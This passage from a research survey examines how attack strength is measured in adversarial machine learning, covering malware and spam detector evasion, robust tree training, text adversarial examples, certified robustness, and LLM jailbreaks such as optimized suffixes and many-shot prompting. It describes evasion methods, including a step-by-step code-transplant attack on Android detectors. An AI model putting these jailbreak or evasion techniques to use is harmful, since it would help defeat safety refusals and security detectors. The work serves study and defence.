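| Attack | How the malware keeps working | Clean-up that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the objects in a PDF | Sandbox test | Ignoring font objects |
| Append bytes to a Windows program | The existing code stays the same | Deleting the extra bytes |
| Add system calls that do nothing | Sandbox test | Running the program and discarding such calls |
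| Add entries to an Android app's manifest | The attack only adds entries | Deleting permissions the app never uses |

Font objects are in the table because Xu, Qi and Evans found that the presence of fonts strongly affected the detectors' verdicts, even though fonts have nothing to do with whether a file is malicious. An attacker can add them with almost no effort, but a defender can remove that advantage just as easily.

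The manifest in the last row is the file where an Android app declares its permissions and components. Grosse and colleagues attacked Android detectors by adding entries to it, up to a fixed number of features, which is an L0 limit like those in the spam studies. This limit does not measure whether the additions would survive a check for unused permissions, and Pierazzi and colleagues expect that they would not.

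Demontis and colleagues designed a defence to raise the same count. Their detector, Sec-SVM, is a linear SVM with a cap on the size of each weight, an idea Dekel and Shamir had already used. If an app has to lose 4 points to pass as harmless and no weight can exceed 0.25, the attacker has to change at least 16 features.

### One transplant can change dozens of features

How much work 16 changes take depends on how the attacker makes them. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Sec-SVM by copying working code from harmless apps into malicious ones:

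1. They took the 500 features that the classifier treated as the strongest evidence of a harmless app, and looked for up to five pieces of code containing each one.
2. They cut out each piece together with the functions it calls and the statements that prepare its inputs.
3. They inserted each piece into a nearly empty app to see which features it brought along.
4. For each malicious app, they ranked the pieces by how much they would lower its score, and selected pieces until the classifier's verdict changed.
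5. They inserted the selected pieces behind conditions that are always false but are hard for an analysis program to resolve, so the new code never runs and the program can't easily tell that it is unused.

The features of the finished app are

φ(z′) = x + δ + η,

where x is the original feature vector, δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η holds the side-effect features that came with the code. Side effects can help or harm the attack, because the attacker didn't choose them for their weights.

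Suppose a malicious app scores 3 and must score below 0 to evade a classifier whose weights are capped at 0.25. The attacker inserts one piece of code taken from another app, which adds 40 features. Of these, 25 lower the score by 0.2 each and 15 raise it by 0.1 each, so the score falls by 3.5 and the app evades detection. A tester who allows at most 10 changed features would call the detector safe in this case, even though the attack takes only one insertion, because 10 features can lower the score by at most 2.5.

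The experiment used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. Before any attack, an ordinary linear SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set. Sec-SVM detected 4,108, missing 1,222 more because of its capped weights. Against both detectors, every detected app that came through the transplant process evaded detection. Making an evasive app took a few minutes on average, and the attacker had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM.

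These figures favour the attacker in some ways. The attacker knew the classifier's weights, and the success rate leaves out apps on which the transplant software crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and ran the altered apps on a simulated phone, but this couldn't test every function.

The attack did limit one kind of change, the permissions it added to an app. Early versions added so many that the app might look suspicious, so each transplanted piece could later add at most one permission, and none that Android's documentation lists as dangerous. This limit is also a budget, but it applies to changes an analyst would notice.

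Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a working attack can exist only if some change to the feature vector evades the classifier and respects the limits of real objects. So if a test on feature vectors allows every change that a real attacker could make and finds no evasion, the classifier is safe. An arbitrary cap on the number of changed features breaks this argument, because it forbids changes that a real attacker can make with a single transplant.

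A successful change to the feature vector guarantees a working attack if the attacker can set every feature independently. Someone editing the pixels of an image file can do this, which is one reason norms caused less trouble for images, but someone modifying software usually can't. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, requires that attacks computed on features correspond to files someone can build. Carlini (2021) included "Lp perturbations don't matter" in a list of ways malware differs from the usual research problems.

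### Decision trees and exact distances

Detectors of malware, phishing and online fraud often use decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an account has posted more than 50 tweets, and assigns a label at the end of each path. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. Gradient attacks don't work directly on trees, because a small change to a feature usually has no effect unless the value crosses a threshold, where the output can change abruptly.

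Kantchelian and colleagues found a way to compute the smallest successful change exactly. They expressed the path an input takes through each tree in the ensemble as a set of equations and inequalities, then used a solver to find the closest input that the ensemble misclassifies. The method works with any of the four norms, but a single input can take up to an hour.

They also tried to strengthen an ensemble by training it on attacks that changed few features. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, note that this made the ensemble weaker against attacks measured by L1 and L2. Training a detector against attacks that change few features can therefore leave it more exposed to attacks that make small changes to many features.

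### Rules with prices

Norms also treat raising and lowering a feature as equally difficult, and they can't easily describe a change from one category to another. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) replaced the norm with a list of rules in *TREANT*. Each rule names a feature, the values for which the rule applies, how far the attacker may move the feature, and how much of the attacker's budget this uses. In one example, the attacker may use 20 units of budget to raise a wine's alcohol content by up to half a percentage point if it starts below 11%. The attacker can use any rules in any order, as often as they apply, until the budget runs out.

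Their rules for a set of census records show how such a budget works:

| Change | Price |
|---|---|
| "Never worked" becomes "works without pay" | 1 |
| "Divorced" or "separated" becomes "never married" | 1 |
| Occupation becomes "other service" | 1 |
| Education falls by one level | 20 |
| Capital gain rises by up to $2,000 | 50 |
| Working week rises by up to 4 hours | 100 |

The smallest attack budget that Calzavara and colleagues tested was 30. With that budget, an attacker can change marital status, occupation and education, which together use 22, but can't add a single working hour, which would use 100. An L0 limit of one feature would instead allow the extra hour and forbid making the other three changes together.

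Treant, their training method, accounts for this attacker each time it adds a question to a tree. It sorts the training examples into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that the attacker can send either way. It then chooses the predictions that minimize the worst-case error.

With seven examples whose true values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, ordinary training sends the three lowest to the left, where it predicts their average, −1, and predicts 2 on the right. The squared errors add up to 2. If the attacker can push the example with the value 0 to the right, its error rises from 1 to 4 and the total rises to 5. Treant predicts −1.5 on the left and 1.6 on the right, which limits the total to 3.7. Later questions can give the attacker new options, so Treant restricts those questions so that the attack it has already accounted for remains at least as damaging as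 any other.

The table compares Treant with two earlier methods at the largest budget that Calzavara and colleagues tested on each data set. Adversarial boosting, which Kantchelian and colleagues introduced, adds simulated attacks to the training data. The last column shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common class.

| Data | Treant | Adversarial boosting | Earlier robust trees | Always guessing |
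|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 84.2% | 78.8% | 74.4% | 75% |
| Credit card defaults | 80.9% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 78% |

On the credit data, the earlier methods did no better than guessing and Treant did only slightly better, although it was clearly better than they were at ranking customers by risk.

Calzavara and colleagues chose which features the attacker could change based on each feature's importance and the distribution of its values. They gave no source for how much of the attacker's budget each change uses. In the census data, claiming four extra working hours uses a hundred times as much budget as lying about a divorce, though both are false statements on a form. Which lie is riskier would depend on which documents someone checks. In the credit data, every allowed change uses 10 units, so the budget only limits how many changes the attacker makes. One of those changes raises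 the amount of credit the customer has received, which the bank presumably knows from its own records.

Treant did almost as well when the attacker's budget was considerably larger than training had assumed. But Calzavara and colleagues varied only the total budget, and kept the amount each change used the same in training and testing. Their experiments don't show how well a detector would do if it were trained with the wrong amounts.

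### Different prices for raising and lowering

Chen and colleagues gave each feature one penalty for raising it and another for lowering it. Removing a digital signature from malware is easy, for instance, but adding a valid one from Microsoft is very hard. Incer and colleagues had used this kind of asymmetry to train classifiers that an attacker can't evade by raising certain features. Chen and colleagues penalized changes in both directions, since lowering a feature can also make an attack less useful.

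They tested the idea on harmful links in tweets. Spammers hide the final web page behind a chain of redirects, which often runs through hijacked or rented servers in several countries. Chen and colleagues used 25 features of the links and accounts and sorted each change into one of four price categories. Here are five of the features:

| Feature | Price of lowering | Price of raising |
|---|---|---|
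| Distance covered by the redirect chain | High | Negligible |
| Countries in the redirect chain | Medium | Negligible |
| Internet addresses per final page | Low | High |
| Tweets sent by the account | Negligible | Medium |
| Hashtags | Negligible | Low |

Spammers use whatever machines they can get, so they have little control over where those machines are. To host the final page at more addresses, they have to pay for more servers whose owners tolerate abuse. An account that sends far more tweets than other users is easy to spot.

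The total cost of an attack is

Σ uⱼ · (increase in feature j) + Σ dⱼ · (decrease in feature j),

where uⱼ is the price of raising feature j by one unit and dⱼ is the price of lowering it. Chen and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. In one version, the negligible, low and medium prices are 1, 2 and 4, and the high price is infinite.

Suppose a spammer could evade the detector by lowering either the number of hashtags by 0.10 or the number of countries by 0.03. The hashtag change costs 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 and the country change costs 0.03 × 4 = 0.12, so the spammer would rather lower the number of hashtags, even though the country change is much smaller under L1, L2 and L∞.

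In training, Chen and colleagues limited how far an attacker could move each feature according to its cost category. In one model, the limit was 0.12 for negligible cost, 0.06 for low, 0.03 for medium and zero for high. They compared their models with an ordinary one and three trained against a plain L∞ limit, using Kantchelian and colleagues' solver to find the lowest-cost evasion of each.

| Training | Accuracy | Legitimate links wrongly flagged | Average cost of evasion |
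|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| L∞ limit of 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| L∞ limit of 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| L∞ limit of 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Priced limits of 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Priced limits of 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |

In Chen and colleagues' main result, one model made evasion 10.6 times as expensive as the ordinary model did. Training against an unrealistic L∞ limit raised that factor to as much as 15.6, but the model that achieved this wrongly flagged about one legitimate link in eight. Priced limits gave similar protection with fewer false alarms. The last model in the table beat the L∞ model with a limit of 0.03 in all three columns.

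This result suggests that training against the wrong budget can still help against a more realistic one, as Kang and colleagues found for images. An L∞ limit covers the changes that are easy for a spammer to make as well as the hard ones. But a model that must also withstand changes no spammer would make has less information left for telling links apart.

Larger cost-based limits didn't reliably give more protection. When Chen and colleagues raised the first set of limits from 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03 to 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, the average cost of evasion fell from 0.106 to 0.034, and the share of legitimate links wrongly flagged rose to 9.6%. The researchers recommend trying several settings and picking the best compromise, so the final limits depend on the detector's performance as well as the spammer's expenses.

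Chen and colleagues set the prices themselves by reasoning about what spammers rent, what they risk and what brings them money. This is better grounded than a single ε for all features, but the four categories are relative and nobody measured them. The numbers assigned to the categories are even less certain. Chen and colleagues tried four sets of ratios and calculated the prices for each test from the limits used in training. For example, limits of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03 give prices of 1, 2 and 4. The factor of 10.6 therefore applies to a spammer whose costs have the proportions the developer assumed. Chen and colleagues write that a price could be a dollar amount, but their experiment doesn't use any.

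### What ε means in bytes

Some researchers still use norms for data of this kind. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) attacked systems that detect intrusions from summaries of network connections, which might include the number of bytes sent and received, the number of packets, and several yes/no flags. Li rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and set an L∞ limit ε between 0.01 and 0.50.

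An ε of 0.05 lets each feature change by up to 5% of its range, but what that means in practice depends on the feature. If a byte count ranges up to 100,000, an attacker could add 5,000 bytes to a connection that sends 1,024, making its traffic nearly six times as large. A flag could change by 0.05, but no real connection would have the resulting value because a flag can only be 0 or 1.

Packet counts also have to be whole numbers. On one data set, Li rounded the altered values to check how much the attack depended on fractions of a packet. Rounding made no measurable difference at ε = 0.01, but it lowered the success rate by 3.6% at 0.05 and by 22 to 26% at 0.15 and above.

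Li's attacker could change only features the sender controls directly, such as the bytes and packets sent, and not the other computer's replies or averages over many connections. In one data set, the attacker could change 20 of the 41 features. Li judged limits below 0.15 plausible for most traffic features, and limits of 0.30 to 0.50 beyond what an attacker could realistically do.

This is still an attack on feature vectors. The altered byte count and average packet size might contradict each other, and Li did not send the altered traffic over a network or check that the intrusion would still work. An intruder copying stolen files can pad the traffic but can't remove file data from it without losing part of what was stolen.

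Li built the attacks on a substitute model and tried them on two conventional classifiers and seven language models, which received the connection summaries as text. The table shows how often the attacks changed a correct answer, averaged over each group.

| Data set | Language models, ε = 0.01 | Language models, ε = 0.50 | Conventional, ε = 0.01 | Conventional, ε = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 27.4% | 28.9% | 8.7% | 21.9% |
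| UNSW-NB15 | 23.0% | 34.5% | 9.0% | 27.5% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 70.9% | 75.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 46.6% | 58.3% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 17.4% | 33.8% |

Raising the limit fiftyfold made surprisingly little difference to the language models. Li suggests this is because even a small change to a number can alter several pieces of the text a language model reads, but did not test this explanation separately. In a further test on RT-IoT2022, random changes to the permitted features fooled one language model 45% of the time, compared with 61% for the planned attack. For these classifiers, ε is a poor measure of attack strength, since almost any change may be enough to fool them.

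The average for the conventional models combines two very different results. The attacks rarely fooled the small neural network, perhaps because the substitute was an ensemble of trees, which works very differently. LightGBM, also an ensemble of trees, was easier to fool than the language models on HIKARI-2021 but much harder to fool than they were on RT-IoT2022.

### What attackers have been seen to do

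None of these budgets came from watching attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do and concluded that attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. This is weak evidence by itself, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed and the attacker has no reason to report it. In a presentation of the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

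They also examined the commercial phishing detector from NIST's example of cropped and blurred pages. Most of the pages that left the detector uncertain were unlike anything in its training data. A smaller group used tricks that had been around for decades.

Similar doubts apply to attacks on network intrusion detectors. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews of such attacks for ignoring that modern detectors change over time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that the detector isn't built to answer their queries. It considers blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, to be the most practical attack.

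*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients could still search systematically by trying random changes, keeping the best one and repeating, much as Xu, Qi and Evans did with PDFs. This attacker would need more attempts than one with gradients, but could end up with a similar file. So although the absence of gradients in practice is a good reason to question how researchers measure the work of an attack, the resulting files may still appear.

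The classifier is also rarely the only obstacle. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, while companies use it as one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries. The system combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. A budget for evading one classifier doesn't include the effort of getting past the other layers.

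Published measurements rarely include that effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and those three counted expenses but not the attacker's own labour.

Query counts can miss how long an attack takes to develop, as a 2021 contest suggests. Contestants had to alter phishing pages to get them past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their own knowledge of phishing. Submission time isn't a record of hours worked, but a phisher in a hurry might well have preferred the third-placed team's approach.

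## Text and prompts, 2017 to 2026: edits, fluency and token limits

Small changes to a photograph can be invisible, but a reader who compares two versions of a sentence can always find the altered letter, and changing one word may reverse the meaning. From 2017 on, researchers who attacked text classifiers therefore limited the number of edits, or how far the meaning could drift. People who attack chatbots usually write the whole prompt themselves, so there is often no original text to compare it with.

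### Why norms don't work for words

A simple way to turn a word into numbers is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that word's position and a 0 in the position of every other word in the vocabulary. The swap from "good" to "terrific" is therefore as large, under every norm, as the swap from "good" to "bad". *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the sentence "this was a good movie", for which a classifier ought to change its answer after the swap to "bad". An attacker also can't make a smaller change than such a swap, because there is no input partway between the two words.

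Norms also need both inputs to have the same length. Adding an "x" to the front of "free" moves every letter one place to the right, so "free" and "xfree" differ in four of five positions, although the edit distance between them is 1.

Neural networks usually convert each word into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that puts words with similar uses close together. One could set an L2 limit on changes to those numbers. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, rejected this idea because it assumes that nobody would notice if every word were replaced by a near neighbour. Replacing every word in this way usually leaves text that is no longer a sentence, whereas a tiny change to every pixel leaves a picture intact.

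### Character flips

Ebrahimi's co-authors included Daniel Lowd, who had studied good-word attacks on spam filters twelve years earlier. Their attack replaces, inserts or deletes single characters. They described its limit as an L0 distance and allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters in a news item, or 25 in an item of 250. The target was a neural network that read news items character by character and sorted them into four topics. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the network's label for a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology.

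The attack rarely needed its whole budget. On average, it changed 4.18% of the characters to make the network assign a wrong answer a probability of at least 50%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people could still follow the text by having online workers sort 600 items by topic, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered items. A separate rule helped keep the altered text readable by allowing an edit only if the result was not a word in the classifier's vocabulary. "Mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon", although the 10% cap would have allowed both.

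For training, they set a different limit of 20%, because it gave the best accuracy on held-out news. The attack strength used to train the SVMs and tree ensembles was also chosen based on the classifier's performance. Training at the 20% limit reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%.

### A share of the words

Alzantot and colleagues replaced whole words with near-synonyms, as some simulated spammers had done in 2004. They let the attacker change at most 20% of the words in a film review and 25% in a second task, in which a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. They explained that a higher limit would raise the success rate but lower the quality of the altered text.

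| Task | Cap | Average share changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, up to 100 words | 20% | 14.7% | 97% |
| Sentences of about 9 words | 25% | 23% | 70% |

A quarter of nine words is about two words, while a fifth of a hundred is twenty. The researchers attributed the lower success rate to the short sentences. The search method also mattered, since a simpler search that picked replacements one by one succeeded only 52% of the time on the film reviews.

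Twenty volunteers then labeled 100 altered reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of their labels matched the sentiment of the original review. They also rated how similar the two versions were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues called this a small difference, though it is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

*TextAttack* (2020), a toolkit for running published attacks, keeps the experiment's 20% cap as a setting in its version of the attack, along with the original limit of 0.5 on the distance between the embeddings of a word and its replacement.

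Capping the share of words an attacker may change can rank two classifiers differently from capping the number. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked several classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model. Successful attacks changed 6.1% of the words in film reviews and 22.0% in news items. The news classifier looks more than three times as hard to fool by share, but easier to fool by number. The reviews averaged 215 words and the news items 43, so the attacker changed roughly 13 words in a review and 9 in a news item.

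### Thresholds on similarity

Jin and colleagues dropped the cap on words and limited the change in meaning. Their attack, TextFooler, accepts an altered text X′ only if

Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is an automatic score for how similar the two texts are. Here ε is the smallest similarity allowed, so a larger ε gives the attacker less freedom.

The score is a cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

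cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖₂ ‖v‖₂).

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the embedding of one word is (3, 4). A word at (4, 3) has a similarity to it of 24/25 = 0.96, and a word at (5, 0) has a similarity of 15/25 = 0.6. An attack with a threshold of 0.7 could use the first as a replacement but not the second.

TextFooler sets one threshold for the similarity between each original word and its replacement, and another for the similarity between the original and altered texts, each of which a separate network turns into a single vector. Jin and colleagues set the word threshold to 0.7 after trying it out, to balance having enough replacements against keeping the meaning. With these limits, the attack cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%.

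The reliability of a similarity score depends on the embeddings used to compute it. Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so ordinary embeddings tend to put them close together. Both synonym attacks used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.

### What happened under stricter limits

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked whether the two synonym attacks met their own constraints. In one successful TextFooler attack, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which seems correct for the new wording.

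Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot's attack 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked only how similar two texts were, which Morris and colleagues thought misleading because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if they mean different things. This may explain why Alzantot's volunteers judged the attack more favourably. They also had to say only whether a review was positive or negative, which can stay the same even when much of the review's content is lost.

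A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the other attack's. People shown a mixture of real and altered sentences told them apart correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose new thresholds for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole texts, and added the grammar checker. (They give the original word threshold as 0.5, although Jin's paper has 0.7.)

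| Data | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

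Most of the fall came from the word threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other limits, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker changed the rate by about two percentage points at most. Ebrahimi and colleagues had seen something similar in 2017, when they tried their own attack on whole words. They required a minimum similarity of 0.8 and applied a few rules of grammar, and found only 41 successful examples, or 2% of the reviews they tried.

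Differences in limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than those of Alzantot's attack, but its limits were looser. Under identical limits, Alzantot's search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, at 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones. Alzantot's search also sent over 40 times as many queries.

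These thresholds have better support than most budgets because people's judgements determined them. But those judgements concern what a text means, and some attackers care less about that than others. Morris and colleagues point out that someone submitting a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, while someone sharing an illegal PDF can alter it as openly as the boxing pirate alters the video. A spammer can tolerate a grammar mistake in most sentences. The strict success rates usefully measure how often a classifier gives different labels to texts with the same meaning, but they would understate the danger from a spammer.

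### Certificates that count edits

Those rates also depend on the attack, and a better search might succeed more often. Randomised smoothing had ruled this out for images by adding numerical noise to copies of each image, but adding 0.07 to a word or a byte makes no sense. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead deleted random parts of each copy and took the most common label.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose an attacker replaces r words, and the program deletes each word with probability p. In a share pʳ of the copies, it deletes all r of the replaced words. Those copies are the same whether they come from the original text or the altered one, so they get the same labels. In the worst case every other copy changes its label. If a share μ of the original's copies had label A, the altered text keeps at least

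μ − (1 − pʳ).

With two possible labels, A still wins if this is above one half. For p = 0.9 and μ = 0.98, the guaranteed value is 0.51 after six word replacements and 0.46 after seven, so the certificate covers six. Huang and colleagues proved that insertions and deletions can't do more harm than replacements, so the certificate covers any mixture of six edits.

The deletion probability p limits the certificate even when the classifier gives every copy the same label, because pʳ must stay above one half to certify r edits. The maximum is six edits at p = 0.9 and 138 at p = 0.995. Covering more edits requires deleting more of the input, which leaves less for the classifier to use.

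When Huang and colleagues deleted 99.5% of the bytes in Windows programs, malware detection accuracy fell surprisingly little, from 98.9% to 96.5%. The median certificate covered 137 edited bytes, which was almost the maximum but only about 0.06% of a file. For context, they also ran a set of rules that analysts use to recognise malware. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule.

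Huang and colleagues suggested that edit distance reflects an attacker's effort, because many attacks on malware detectors make one small change after another, so a larger edit distance takes more rounds. But an attacker who appends a block of bytes to a program can add thousands at once. Huang and colleagues also tried six published attacks without limiting the edits, and four of them changed the files by far more than the certificate covers. Smoothing still made most of the attacks less successful, but it guarantees nothing outside the certified distance.

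*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to text, using the word as the unit. The table also lists the largest certificate possible at each deletion rate.

| Text | Average length in words | Share deleted | Largest possible certificate | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News items (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 3 words | 2 words |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 6 words | 2 words |
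| Email (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 90% | 6 words | 6 words |
| News reports (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 6 words | 6 words |
| News reports (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 13 words | 8 words |

The size of a certificate depends heavily on how repetitive the evidence is. Spam is easy to recognise from a tenth of its words, but the verdict of a film review may depend on a single "not". Six words is also a small number for email. The best-informed spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiments added nine words to get past one filter and 29 to get past the other, although those filters were much simpler than these.

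A newer version deletes more from long texts than from short ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that this increased the average certified distance by more than 50%, and the number of texts inside the median certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only about five more words of distance, because each additional word in the CERT-ED results multiplies the number of covered texts by more than a million.

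As with images, these smoothing certificates rely on random samples. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids sampling by calculating the most that one character edit can change the gap between the scores of two labels. If the gap is 3.2 and an edit can change it by at most 1.5, two edits can't reverse the order. The paper's network was correct, and guaranteed to stay correct, on 38.80% of short news items for one character edit and 13.93% for two. By comparison, HotFlip's cap would allow about 25 edits in an item of 250 characters.

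A larger certificate isn't always better for text. Huang and colleagues noted in 2023 that "He likes cat" is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier certified against any one-word change to the first sentence must give all three the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. The same problem arose with digits that people had edited within the pixel limits. In 2025, Huang and colleagues called edit distance "a syntactic surrogate" for preserving meaning. In *CluCERT* (2025), Wang, Jin and colleagues try to account for meaning more directly by certifying language models against changes such as synonym swaps and filtering out random variants whose meaning has drifted.

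### Prompts without an original

A chatbot's developer trains it to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets it to answer one anyway. The model acts as a classifier in that it answers some requests and refuses others. The attacker wants a useful answer and writes the prompt from scratch. The prompt doesn't need to pass for an earlier text, so there is no original from which to measure an edit distance.

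Some researchers restore a fixed part of the input by considering everything the model receives. Before a user's message reaches the model, the application adds its own instructions, called the system prompt, and markers that separate the speakers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps these constant and lets the attacker change only the message. This describes an ordinary chat user accurately, but it doesn't limit how much the attacker can write.

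The guarantee for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, is stated in terms of how many characters the defender changes. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in the incoming prompt and assumes that an attack stops working once at least k characters have changed. Because k describes how fragile the attack is, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who finds a prompt that still works after more changes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this all-or-nothing assumption with a probability that the attack still works after k changes, which must be estimated from known attacks.

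In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) found that papers on jailbreaks reported different combinations of fluency, number of queries, running time and prompt length, which made the attacks hard to compare.

### Suffix length

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues left the user's request unchanged and had a program choose a suffix of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads. They changed only the suffix because they wanted one that would work with any request. The budget is the number of tokens in the suffix.

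A token limit on the suffix resembles the cap on added words in the spam experiments, and it restricts the attacker about as little. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10¹¹² possible suffixes of 25 tokens. The suffix doesn't have to make sense, and the attacker can reuse it.

A suffix's length is also a poor measure of its effect. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues built on small open models worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude, in the versions available in 2023.

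More tokens can make an attack weaker. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) uses a 25-token suffix because that length did best in a test on one model, Gemma-7B, with 1,000 search steps. Shorter and longer suffixes did worse, and 60 tokens had the lowest success rate. A longer suffix gives the search more tokens to vary, so with unlimited steps it should do at least as well, but it made the search harder. Very long suffixes also tended to make the model answer an unrelated request. The figure of 25 is therefore the best length found for one search method on one model, not a limit on what an attacker could use.

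### The number of examples

In 2024 Anil and colleagues studied prompts that contain many examples of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so with enough examples a model may comply too. The measure of attack strength is the number of examples, called shots. Researchers became interested in this measure because newer models could read much longer prompts.

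Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law. They measured the negative log-likelihood of the unwanted answer, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. For n examples it is roughly

L(n) = C · n^(−α),

where C and α are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of n multiplies L by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 0.8 and L is 10 with four examples. With 256 examples, after six doublings, L is 2.6, and the probability of that exact answer has risen from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 14. The first doubling took four more examples and the last took 128. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

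*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. According to the paper, the measure is useful because the curve has a regular shape, so a developer can estimate how a model would respond to more examples than its context window currently holds.

The number of examples tracks the strength of this attack much better than suffix length tracks the strength of the suffix attack. It is less clear whether the number of examples also tracks effort. Someone has to obtain the examples and pay for the tokens, but a set that works can be reused. The number of examples is limited by the longest prompt the model accepts, which the developer sets.

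### Fluency

The suffixes from automatic searches usually look like gibberish, so a filter can detect them. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a text contains rare combinations of words. Most researchers had calculated it with a large language model. Boreiko and colleagues instead used simple counts from a collection of a trillion tokens, so that the perplexity limit would be the same for every model under attack and anyone could see which words had raised the score.

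Their version looks at pairs of neighbouring tokens. The probability of a token w after a token v is

P(w | v) = (times w follows v) / (times v occurs),

with 1 added to the count for each pair so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The program slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

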